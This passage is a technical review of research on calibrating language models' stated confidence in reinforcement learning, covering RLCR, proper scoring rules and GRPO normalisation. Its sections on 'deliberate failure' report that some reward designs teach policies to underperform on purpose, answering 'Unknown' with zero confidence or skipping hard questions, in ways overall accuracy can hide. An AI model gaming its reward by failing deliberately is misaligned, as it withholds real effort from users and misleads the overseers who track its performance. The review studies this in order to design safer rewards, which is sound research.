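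*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tests reinforcement learning more directly. It compares an ordinary model, a version fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and a model that another developer had trained further with reinforcement learning. The table shows each model's stated confidence on the AIME 2024 and 2025 exams.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
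| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (supervised on reasoning) | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B (further reinforcement learning) | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 |

ECE and AUROC improved after the reinforcement learning, even though accuracy fell. Average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, so it was at most 69.6%, far below the near-certainty that Ma and colleagues measured. In a pair of 14B models, ECE also fell, from 0.342 to 0.222.

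The improvement didn't extend to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the three 32B models had ECEs of 0.623, 0.702 and 0.624. Each figure covers only the questions that model attempted. The reasoning models attempted many that the ordinary model declined, so their questions may have been harder.

### Whether different measures explain the disagreement

Yaldiz et al. measured the probability of the answer token (token confidence), while Yoon et al. and Zeng et al. measured stated confidence. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two in the same models. Without reasoning, token confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80. After reasoning, stated confidence did better in 4 of 7 cases, and correctness typically explained less than 1% of the variation in token confidence.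 Token confidence can therefore be almost useless even when a model's stated confidence is fairly good.

The calibration of the two measures also seems to move in opposite directions as the reasoning continues. Yoon and colleagues found that the stated confidence of reasoning models became steadily better calibrated, while *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that token confidence became worse calibrated.

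Measuring confidence by agreement between sampled answers gives yet another result. When Nakkiran and colleagues had pretrained models reason through mathematics problems, the models became underconfident by this measure. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples disagreed with it. Agreement estimates the chance, before the policy starts on a problem, that it will solve it. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes this from the chance that a particular answer is right, given the reasoning behind it.

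Better stated confidence isn't necessarily a better estimate of correctness. Kumaran later asked each model whether to give its answer to a user or withdraw it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average.

The choice of measure can't fully explain the conflicting results, because Ma and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both measured stated confidence. The AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532 in Ma's training run, but in Zeng's comparison it was 0.813 before reinforcement learning and 0.928 after. Reasoning length may explain the difference. Ma and colleagues limited responses to 3,000 tokens during training, while Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000 in their tests, which lets the model do much more of the backtracking that helped in Yoon's experiments. To test this, researchers would need to train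 the same model on the same reward with short and with long reasoning, which none of these groups did.

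## Adding a score for stated confidence to the reward

Developers who want honest stated confidence have to score it, because a correctness-only reward ignores it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added such a score in a method called RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards). The policy reasons about a question, answers it, writes a short analysis of what could be wrong, and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is the usual 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier score of c:

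right answer: 1 − (1 − c)²

wrong answer: −c²

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. At 20%, they earn 0.36 and −0.04.

### Why honesty and accuracy both pay

If an answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²] = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. It is then p², so an answer that is more likely to be right earns more on average. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09. Writing nonsense with 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score but a total reward of 0, which is less than the average for any attempt with some chance of success and honestly stated confidence.

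For the same reason, RLCR doesn't get the model to say "I don't know" again. A guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, still has a positive expected reward of 0.0025, so the policy should keep guessing but also state its low confidence. Damani and colleagues asked their models who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018 (it was Annick Bricaud). The model trained only on correctness answered "Laurence C. Smith" with 100% confidence, while the RLCR model answered "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25%.

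The confidence score also changes the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Under RLCR, this difference is 2c, where c is the stated confidence, so it is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. Under a correctness-only reward, it is always 1. RLCR therefore gives a policy less incentive to improve on questions where its confidence is low.

### RLCR compared with correctness-only training

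Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation. One pair of runs used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each question comes with several paragraphs and the answer requires facts from two of them. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A second pair of runs used 15,000 mathematics problems from Big-Math. The table shows each model's results on the kind of task it was trained on, and its averages over five or six sets of other tasks.

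| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics: correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
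| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR greatly reduced ECE on the training tasks with almost no loss of accuracy. The correctness-only model's accuracy and ECE on HotpotQA add up to 1, as they would if it stated 100% confidence every time. On other tasks, correctness-only training left the models worse calibrated than they were before it.

The RLCR model had one advantage in this comparison, because it analyzed its uncertainty before stating its confidence, while the correctness-only model had to state its confidence straight after its answer. Damani and colleagues therefore tested each model with the other's prompt. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 when it wrote the analysis, and the RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when it didn't, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

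RLCR's calibration on unfamiliar tasks was uneven. Its ECE was 0.34 on SimpleQA, where it got 12% of the questions right, and 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where it got 91% right. Most of the error must be overconfidence on SimpleQA, since so few answers were right, and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA, since so few were wrong. The model lowered its confidence on hard questions and raised it on easy ones, but not by enough. The correctness-only model had a much better ECE on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, because it was always nearly certain and the test was easy. But its AUROC there was 0.50, compared with 0.73 for RLCR.

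Damani and colleagues also checked whether the stated confidences were consistent with each other. If a model gives several different answers to a question and only one can be right, their confidences shouldn't add up to more than 1. The RLCR model's sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks they were often higher, though still nearer to 1 than the correctness-only model's.

The gains also depended on the model. Compared with correctness-only training on HotpotQA, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. In mathematics, a separate classifier trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right had an AUROC of 0.78, better than RLCR's 0.67. RLCR matched the classifier when Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the policy on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. But that model's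 accuracy on other tasks fell to 43.8%, partly because it often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a one-line warning to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### When deliberate failure pays

RLCR works only because the confidence score doesn't weigh too much against correctness. Suppose a developer wants better calibration and doubles the weight of the Brier score. Tan and colleagues call this reward Brier-2, and RLCR's reward Brier-1. A right answer now earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one −2c². Honesty is still optimal, and the expected reward for an honest answer is

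p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1)

An honest attempt at a question has a negative expected reward if its chance of success, p, is below 0.5. At p = 0.3, for example, the expected reward is −0.12. If the policy instead writes an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, it gets 0. The reward therefore favors deliberate failure on every question that the policy would get right less than half the time.

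Using the Brier score alone as the reward is worse. If a model states its true probability p of being correct, its expected reward is −p(1 − p). This is highest, at 0, when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong, and an answer that is certain to be wrong is much easier to produce.

Tan and colleagues give three conditions that rule out this problem. As before, f(c) is the reward for a right answer, g(c) is the reward for a wrong answer, and E(c, p) = p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c) is the expected reward.

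1. Higher confidence must raise the reward for a right answer and lower it for a wrong one: f(c) increases with c, and g(c) decreases.
2. Honest confidence must be the only optimum: for every p between 0 and 1, E(c, p) is highest at c = p and nowhere else.
3. A better chance of being right must pay: E(p, p), the expected reward for an honest answer, increases with p.

A correctness-only reward satisfies only weaker versions of these conditions, which allow ties. It never makes failure attractive.

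Tan and colleagues prove a simple test for rewards under which honesty is optimal. As p increases, the expected reward for an honest answer changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), which is smallest near zero confidence, so it is enough to check that a right answer with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under RLCR both earn 0, so it only just passes, and any weight above 1 on the Brier score would fail. Brier-2 fails because the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one 0.

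The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, fails more severely. It gives ln(c) for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, and ln(c) falls without limit as c approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness can offset it. With a bonus of 1, which Tan and colleagues call Log-1, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65.

Safe rewards are easy to construct. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that satisfies the weaker conditions is, apart from added constants, a weighted combination of the t/(1 − t) penalties for wrong answers over all thresholds t. For RLCR, the weight is 2(1 − t).

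### Deliberate failure in training

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different rewards on four datasets to see whether policies learn to fail on purpose. They used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. BigMath and DeepMath contain mathematics problems. Questions in HotpotQA-Modified, which follows Damani and colleagues' design, are easy, medium or hard depending on whether Tan and colleagues removed none, one or both of the needed paragraphs. The table shows percentage accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order. The HotpotQA test set has only one difficulty level.

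| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 95 / 75 / 32 | 53 / 39 / 42 | 63 / 43 / 21 | 66 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 95 / 75 / 31 | 51 / 38 / 40 | 63 / 42 / 20 | 65 |
| Brier-2 | 95 / 75 / 32 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53 / 23 / 10 | 65 |
| Log-1 | 94 / 70 / 27 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 2 | 65 |
| Brier score alone | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
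| Logarithmic score alone | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 |

Without a reward for correctness, accuracy fell to nearly zero in every case. Some models trained with unsafe rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On HotpotQA-Modified, Brier-2 and Log-1 hurt accuracy most on hard questions. Compared with correctness-only training, Brier-2 reduced accuracy by 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones. The policy seems to have learned which questions weren't worth attempting. Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss this selective failure because overall accuracy may still rise during training.

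The thresholds, 0.5 for Brier-2 and 0.65 for Log-1, explain much of the table. With correctness-only training, the policy got 63% of the easy HotpotQA-Modified questions right, which is between the two thresholds. Training with Brier-2 preserved most of that accuracy, while training with Log-1 lost two-thirds of it. On DeepMath, correctness-only accuracy was close to 50% or below at every difficulty level, and both rewards led to a complete collapse. On ordinary HotpotQA it was 66%, just above the higher threshold, and neither reward did much harm.

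Hard BigMath problems don't fit this explanation. The policy got only about a third of them right, so it should have given up, but accuracy was unchanged under Brier-2 and fell by only 5 points under Log-1. Tan and colleagues leave open when deliberate failure emerges. One possible reason the policy kept trying is that small steps towards failure don't always increase the reward. Under Brier-2, the expected reward for an honest answer is lowest at p = 0.25 and rises from there, so a policy that is right 32% of the time gains by becoming slightly more accurate. It would gain from failure only by giving up completely, which it can learn only if some of its rollouts already give up. On a dataset where most problems are worth attempting, such rollouts usually score badly and may disappear early in training.

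Damani and colleagues had found a similar contrast with their own logarithmic version of RLCR. In a toy task, the policy saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give the invalid answer −1 with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic version learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, while ordinary RLCR reached 34.4% accuracy with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for ordinary RLCR.

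A reduced weight and a minimum confidence can make a logarithmic score safe. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the minimum was 1/202. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, the penalty for a right answer at that confidence is exactly 1, which the bonus for correctness offsets. Training with this version matched the accuracy of correctness-only training on all four datasets.

### Training only the confidence

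Developers can also prevent deliberate failure by not training the answer at all. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had a model write its answer, treated that answer as fixed, and used PPO to train only the tokens that state the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The reward was the logarithmic score, with the confidence kept slightly away from 0 and 1 to avoid infinite penalties. Because this training doesn't reinforce any answer tokens, it gives the policy no incentive to answer badly, but also none to answer better.

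The model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The arrows in the table show the change from the original model to the trained one.

| Test set | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.346 → 0.023 | 0.586 → 0.859 | 63.1% → 63.1% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.448 → 0.115 | 0.508 → 0.665 | 50.7% → 51.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.282 → 0.293 | 0.543 → 0.639 | 68.6% → 71.6% |

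The original model mostly stated confidences of 8 or higher, while the trained model used much more of the scale. On MedQA, ECE and AUROC improved without any medical training. On CommonsenseQA, ECE stayed about the same, but the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also trained a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts correctness from the model's internal activations. The probe had a slightly lower ECE than the trained model on TriviaQA (0.019) but transferred less well, with an ECE of 0.210 on MedQA and 0.482 on CommonsenseQA.

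The method also works for questions with several right answers. Training on QAMPARI, where the model lists answers and states a confidence for each, reduced ECE on that dataset from 0.532 to 0.082.

Damani and colleagues tested a similar approach with the Brier score, starting from their correctness-only HotpotQA model. When they trained the whole response on the Brier score alone, accuracy fell to zero. When they trained only the analysis and the confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, against 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may help each other, although Ma and colleagues argue that the two goals conflict during training.

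The starting model could also explain the weak AUROC. Damani and colleagues started from a model trained only for correctness, which stated nearly 100% confidence for everything, so there were few better-calibrated rollouts for training to reinforce. Bani-Harouni and colleagues started from an ordinary chat model, whose confidence was too high but varied more.

### From overconfident to underconfident rewards

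Two rewards can both have their highest expected value when a model states its true chance of being right, yet penalize errors in stated confidence differently. A model's estimate of that chance is never exact, so if the reward penalizes overstated confidence less than understated confidence, training will probably produce an overconfident model.

Tan and colleagues calculate the expected reward that a policy loses by stating c instead of p as E(p, p) − E(c, p). For RLCR this loss is (c − p)², so overconfidence and underconfidence of the same size are penalized equally. They order eight rewards from the one that should produce the most overconfidence to the one that should produce the most underconfidence. The order includes two adjustable families, Overconfidence-k and Underconfidence-k, which move further towards their end of the order as k grows. The Brier-log hybrid, with f(c) = c and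 g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), is at the underconfident end.

The second and third columns of the table, calculated from Tan and colleagues' formulas, give the penalty for stating a confidence of 0.9 or 0.5 when the true probability is 0.7. The last two columns show how Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct behaved after training on BigMath. A positive gap means overconfidence.

| Reward | Cost of stating 0.9 | Cost of stating 0.5 | Average confidence minus accuracy (points) | AUROC |
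|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 | +31.7 | 0.53 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 | +18.3 | 0.67 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 | +3.8 | 0.75 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 | +1.5 | 0.77 |
| Brier-1 (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2.4 | 0.82 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 | +1.9 | 0.83 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 | −4.2 | 0.83 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 | +0.5 | 0.85 |

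The trained models broadly followed the predicted order. The largest differences are near the top of the table, where the penalties are both unequal and very small. Overconfidence-1000 barely penalizes confidence that is too high or too low, so its result may be due more to weak incentives than to the imbalance. AUROC also rises from the top of the table to the bottom, perhaps because larger penalties train the policy more strongly to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Accuracy stayed between 66.7% and 67.7% for all eight rewards.

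The models did not follow the expected order exactly. On BigMath, Underconfidence-4 produced the least confident model, although the Brier-log hybrid should have. The model trained with Overconfidence-1 was slightly less overconfident than the one trained with RLCR. Tan and colleagues found a similar trend on the other datasets and with two other small models, except when they trained Qwen3-4B on DeepMath. They attribute that exception to responses in an invalid format, which lowered accuracy and distorted the comparison.

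A small average gap can also hide large errors. After RLCR training on BigMath, the model was underconfident by 9 points on easy problems and 3 points on medium ones. Since it was overconfident by 2 points overall and the three groups are about equal in size, it must have been overconfident by roughly 20 points on hard problems. A perfectly calibrated model could show some of this pattern if it couldn't tell which problems were hard, but a user who mostly asks hard questions would still see too much confidence.

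A reward that satisfies the three conditions can still lower accuracy. On DeepMath, training with the Brier-log hybrid gave 33% accuracy on easy problems and 29% on hard ones, compared with 53% and 42% for correctness-only training. The conditions require a better answer to earn more, but they don't specify how much more. At p = 0.4, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.40 under a correctness-only reward, 0.16 under RLCR and 0.09 under the hybrid. Giving up earns 0 under all three, so the hybrid gives the model the least incentive to attempt a hard problem.

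## How GRPO's normalisation turns an honest reward into overconfidence

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the training algorithm preserves its incentives. GRPO can distort them because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec found that this division made models severely overconfident even with a proper scoring rule as the reward, and that removing it fixed the problem.

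They studied yes-or-no questions whose outcomes are partly random, such as the result of a laboratory experiment. The model states the probability c that the outcome will be yes, and the reward is the logarithmic score, ln(c) if the outcome is yes and ln(1 − c) if it is no. The model can't influence the outcome, so it can't fail deliberately, which was a problem with some of the rewards for questions with fixed answers.

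### Two experiments

The first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories. Bereket and Leskovec gave each category a random probability of yes between 0 and 1 and drew the outcomes from it. The "language model" was only a table of adjustable numbers that set, for each category, how often it chose each of 99 tokens, from 0.01 to 0.99.

The second experiment used data from a large genetic study to train Qwen3-4B. Researchers in that study used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time and measured how the activity of other genes changed. Each prompt named the targeted gene and 15 genes that characterise a cell trait, and the model had to estimate the probability of a strong effect on that trait. Half of the examples had a strong effect, and the test set contained only targeted genes that were absent from the training data.

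Bereket and Leskovec compared standard GRPO with three alternatives: GRPO without the division, PPO, and RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group.

| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | Gene data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
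| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 75% | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

On the artificial data, training with standard GRPO led the model to output 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5, and 0.01 for every category below it. This explains the size of the calibration error, since true probabilities spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 average 0.75, which is 0.24 below 0.99. Accuracy didn't suffer because it depends only on whether the output is above or below 0.5, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would have missed the problem.

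RLOO doesn't provide independent evidence for the remedy because, as Lambert shows, its advantages are those of GRPO without the division, multiplied by the constant G / (G − 1). PPO is a better check because it gets its baseline from a separate network. Bereket and Leskovec also varied PPO's limit on the size of each update, which is also part of GRPO, and found that this made almost no difference to calibration.

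The figure of 0.292 for Qwen3-4B shows the result of continued GRPO training, and a developer could have obtained a better model by stopping earlier. Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the training step where the other three algorithms had their best validation reward, but GRPO's own validation reward had started to fall much earlier.

### Why the division favours overconfidence

All rollouts in a group face the same outcome. Let μ₁ and σ₁ be the mean and standard deviation of their rewards if the outcome is yes, and μ₀ and σ₀ the same quantities if it is no. Write r(c, 1) and r(c, 0) for the two possible rewards of a prediction c. If the true probability of yes is p, the prediction's true advantage is

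p · (r(c, 1) − μ₁) + (1 − p) · (r(c, 0) − μ₀)

Without the division, GRPO's expected advantage is this value times (G − 1) / G, so the best prediction stays the best. With the division, the expected advantage is approximately

p · (r(c, 1) − μ₁) / (σ₁ + ε) + (1 − p) · (r(c, 0) − μ₀) / (σ₀ + ε)

where ε is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two outcomes now have different divisors. If σ₀ is larger than σ₁, the "no" outcome counts for less than it should.

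For example, suppose the true probability is 0.8 and three rollouts predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. If the outcome is yes, their rewards are −0.36, −0.22 and −0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the outcome is no, they are −1.20, −1.61 and −2.30, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The rewards vary more after the unlikely outcome because ln(1 − c) is steep when c is near 1.

| Prediction | Reward minus mean, if yes | Reward minus mean, if no | Expected advantage without division | Expected advantage with division |
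|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.13 | +0.50 | −0.002 | −0.78 |
| 0.8 | +0.01 | +0.10 | +0.023 | +0.08 |
| 0.9 | +0.12 | −0.60 | −0.021 | +0.70 |

Without the division, the honest prediction of 0.8 has the highest expected advantage. A prediction of 0.9 gains a little in 80% of cases and loses a lot in the other 20%, and the losses outweigh the gains. The division makes the gain and the loss about the same size, +1.20 when the outcome is yes and −1.32 when it is no. Since yes is four times as likely, 0.9 then has a much higher expected advantage than 0.8.

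This bias grows as the policy changes. When predictions lie close together around a value m, σ₀ is about m / (1 − m) times as large as σ₁. The update therefore favours the prediction with odds of

p / (1 − p) × m / (1 − m)

where the odds are the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. With p = 0.8 and m = 0.8, the odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%. Once the predictions have moved to 94%, the favoured odds are 4 × 16 = 64, or 98.5%. The predictions keep rising until they reach the highest available value. The same happens more slowly with a true probability of 0.55, which is why even the categories close to 0.5 ended at an extreme in the artificial experiment. Below 0.5, the predictions fall to the lowest value instead.

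Bereket and Leskovec's simulations show how this loop starts. When the true probability was 0.7 and predictions were spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, GRPO's advantages were nearly correct. When most predictions were close to 0.7, GRPO began to overestimate the advantage of higher predictions, and the error grew as the policy became more confident. Starting with a well-calibrated policy therefore does not prevent overconfidence.

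The formula is approximate because it assumes large groups, and the Qwen3-4B experiment used groups of only four. It also requires all rollouts in a group to be scored against the same outcome. In RLCR, which scores confidence on questions with fixed answers, some rollouts in a group can be right and others wrong, and their rewards are all divided by the same number. The derivation therefore doesn't show that the division would have the same effect in RLCR.

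### Brier rewards and larger models

Bereket and Leskovec trained only with the logarithmic reward, but they calculated that a Brier reward should produce a similar bias and suggested that other proper scoring rules would too. The algebra supports this suggestion for yes-or-no questions, because when predictions lie close together, the ratio of σ₀ to σ₁ is m / (1 − m) for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. With a Brier reward, the standard deviations in the example above are 0.03 and 0.13, again a ratio of about four.

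Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) had found the effect with a Brier reward three months earlier. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast events from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. When asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model wrote that the chance was "almost zero" and then answered 0.000. When they removed only the division, the share of forecasts this extreme fell to 7.9%.

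Extreme forecasts can be right, so these percentages are only indirect evidence of overconfidence. The model trained without the division sometimes wrote gibberish or switched between English and Chinese, so Turtel and colleagues penalised such text and limited response length. After training on 100,000 additional questions, the version without the division had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the original model and 0.043 for Polymarket's prices.

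The largest and most direct replication is *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search a news archive and forecast events with two or more possible outcomes. It ran GRPO with and without the division, using a Brier reward and a logarithmic reward in separate runs. The table shows the results for 3,188 forecasts after 39 training steps. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all possible outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and an invalid forecast gets a 2.

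| Reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without | Invalid forecasts with division | Invalid forecasts without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division seems to have made the forecasts worse. Invalid forecasts explain about half of the gap under the Brier reward, but almost none of it under the logarithmic reward. When Ye and colleagues compared only questions on which both versions gave a valid forecast, the version without the division still scored significantly better, though accuracy didn't differ significantly. The version with the division was more confident, and most of its disadvantage came from poor calibration. The two versions separated likely outcomes from unlikely ones about equally well.

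Ye and colleagues also extended the derivation to more than two outcomes. If outcome k has a true probability of q(k), and rewards have a standard deviation of σ(k) when it occurs, then in large groups the division makes the update favour a forecast proportional to

q(k) / (σ(k) + ε)

With several possible outcomes, dividing by the standard deviation makes the forecast overconfident if the more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations. In other cases it can make the forecast less confident or move probability from one outcome to another. Overconfidence occurred in both comparisons.

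### Training without the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") for mathematics problems. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. Dividing by length spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over more tokens when the answer is long, which weakens the pressure against long wrong answers.

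Dr. GRPO's developers originally dropped the division by the standard deviation, σ, because they considered the extra weight it gave very easy and very hard problems a bias, not because of calibration. Bay and Yearick show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division changes the size of the update on a problem from σ to σ². In a group of eight answers, σ is 0.33 if one is right and 0.5 if four are. The update for the group with one right answer is therefore 66% as large as the update for the group with four when the division is kept, but only 44% as large without it.

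That extra weight can also be useful. Lambert notes that removing the division may be costly when it is important to learn from problems that only one rollout gets right. The evidence on performance is mixed:

- In *Learning to Correct* (2026), models learned to solve mazes from fewer samples with the division, so the researchers kept it.
- *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested models on Countdown, a number puzzle. With the division, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy was 60% instead of 85%, but a 3-billion-parameter model's was 86% instead of 84%.

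Neither result measures calibration, and both concern tasks whose answers a program can check. They give some reason to keep the division for mathematics or puzzles, but not when the reward is a proper scoring rule for random events.

Researchers who train models to state probabilities now often leave out this normalisation, as Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues did. Ye and colleagues report that *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) left it out too. That paper trained an 8-billion-parameter forecaster and found that the model's improved calibration carried over to other kinds of tasks.

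The choice of scoring rule still matters without the division. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used Dr. GRPO to train GPT-OSS-120B on yes-or-no questions about news events, comparing five proper scoring rules. All five lowered ECE from the original model's 0.110, but the results ranged from 0.043 with the logarithmic score to 0.095 with a rule that mainly penalises errors near 50%. The Brier score gave 0.057. They ran each rule only once. None of the runs kept the division, so the experiment shows that Dr. GRPO can produce good calibration at this scale, but not how much removing the division contributes.

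### Replacing the outcome with a probability

Another way to avoid the bias is to score predictions against an estimated probability instead of a single outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) did this with small Qwen2.5 models, using Polymarket's current price as the target. If the price is q, the reward is

q · ln(c) + (1 − q) · ln(1 − c)

The reward no longer depends on how the event turns out, so each group has only one possible standard deviation. Dividing by it changes the size of the advantages but not their order, and c = q remains the best prediction. But the model learns to copy the market, including its mistakes. Bereket and Leskovec point out that good probability estimates are often unavailable in advance, and that training on them limits the model's chance to become more precise than its targets.

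In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict, during an American football game, which team would win. Training on the actual result failed, which they attribute to the randomness of single outcomes and to damage to the model's written reasoning. They replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar position, and stopped the reward from changing the reasoning. The model then matched the betting market's calibration when it predicted without reasoning first. This approach needs many comparable past events, which one-off political questions usually lack.

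## Training confidence separately from correctness

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence from the correctness reward, improved calibration with almost no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues dispute that one reward can serve both aims, arguing that the update that most improves accuracy works against the update that most improves calibration. Their method, DCPO (Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization), therefore gives the answer and the confidence separate advantages.

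### Whether the gradients conflict

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises some quantity fastest. The theorem of Ma and colleagues applies to one question at a time. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence attached to that response. Accuracy a is the average of R over the policy's responses, C is the average of φ, and ℓ(C, a) is a calibration loss that grows with C whenever C is above a.

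The theorem makes two assumptions: the policy is overconfident on the question (C > a), and right responses tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones (Cov(R, φ) > 0). Then

⟨gradient of a, gradient of −ℓ⟩ = −(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ) < 0

where the brackets stand for an inner product that measures parameter changes by their effect on the policy's output probabilities. A negative value means that the two gradients point in partly opposite directions.

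For example, suppose 40% of the policy's responses are correct, with a confidence of 0.95, and the other 60% are wrong, with a confidence of 0.85. Average confidence is 0.89, already far too high for 40% accuracy. If training raises the share of correct responses to 50%, average confidence rises to 0.90.

But accuracy has risen too, so the gap between confidence and accuracy has shrunk from 0.49 to 0.40. The proof misses this because it treats a as a fixed target when it differentiates the loss, even though a changes with the policy. If the loss is the squared gap (C − a)² and the missing term is put back, the inner product becomes

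2(C − a) · (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

which is never negative, because φ lies between 0 and 1. A step towards higher accuracy then helps calibration or leaves it unchanged. This fits the training runs in which ECE fell as accuracy rose.

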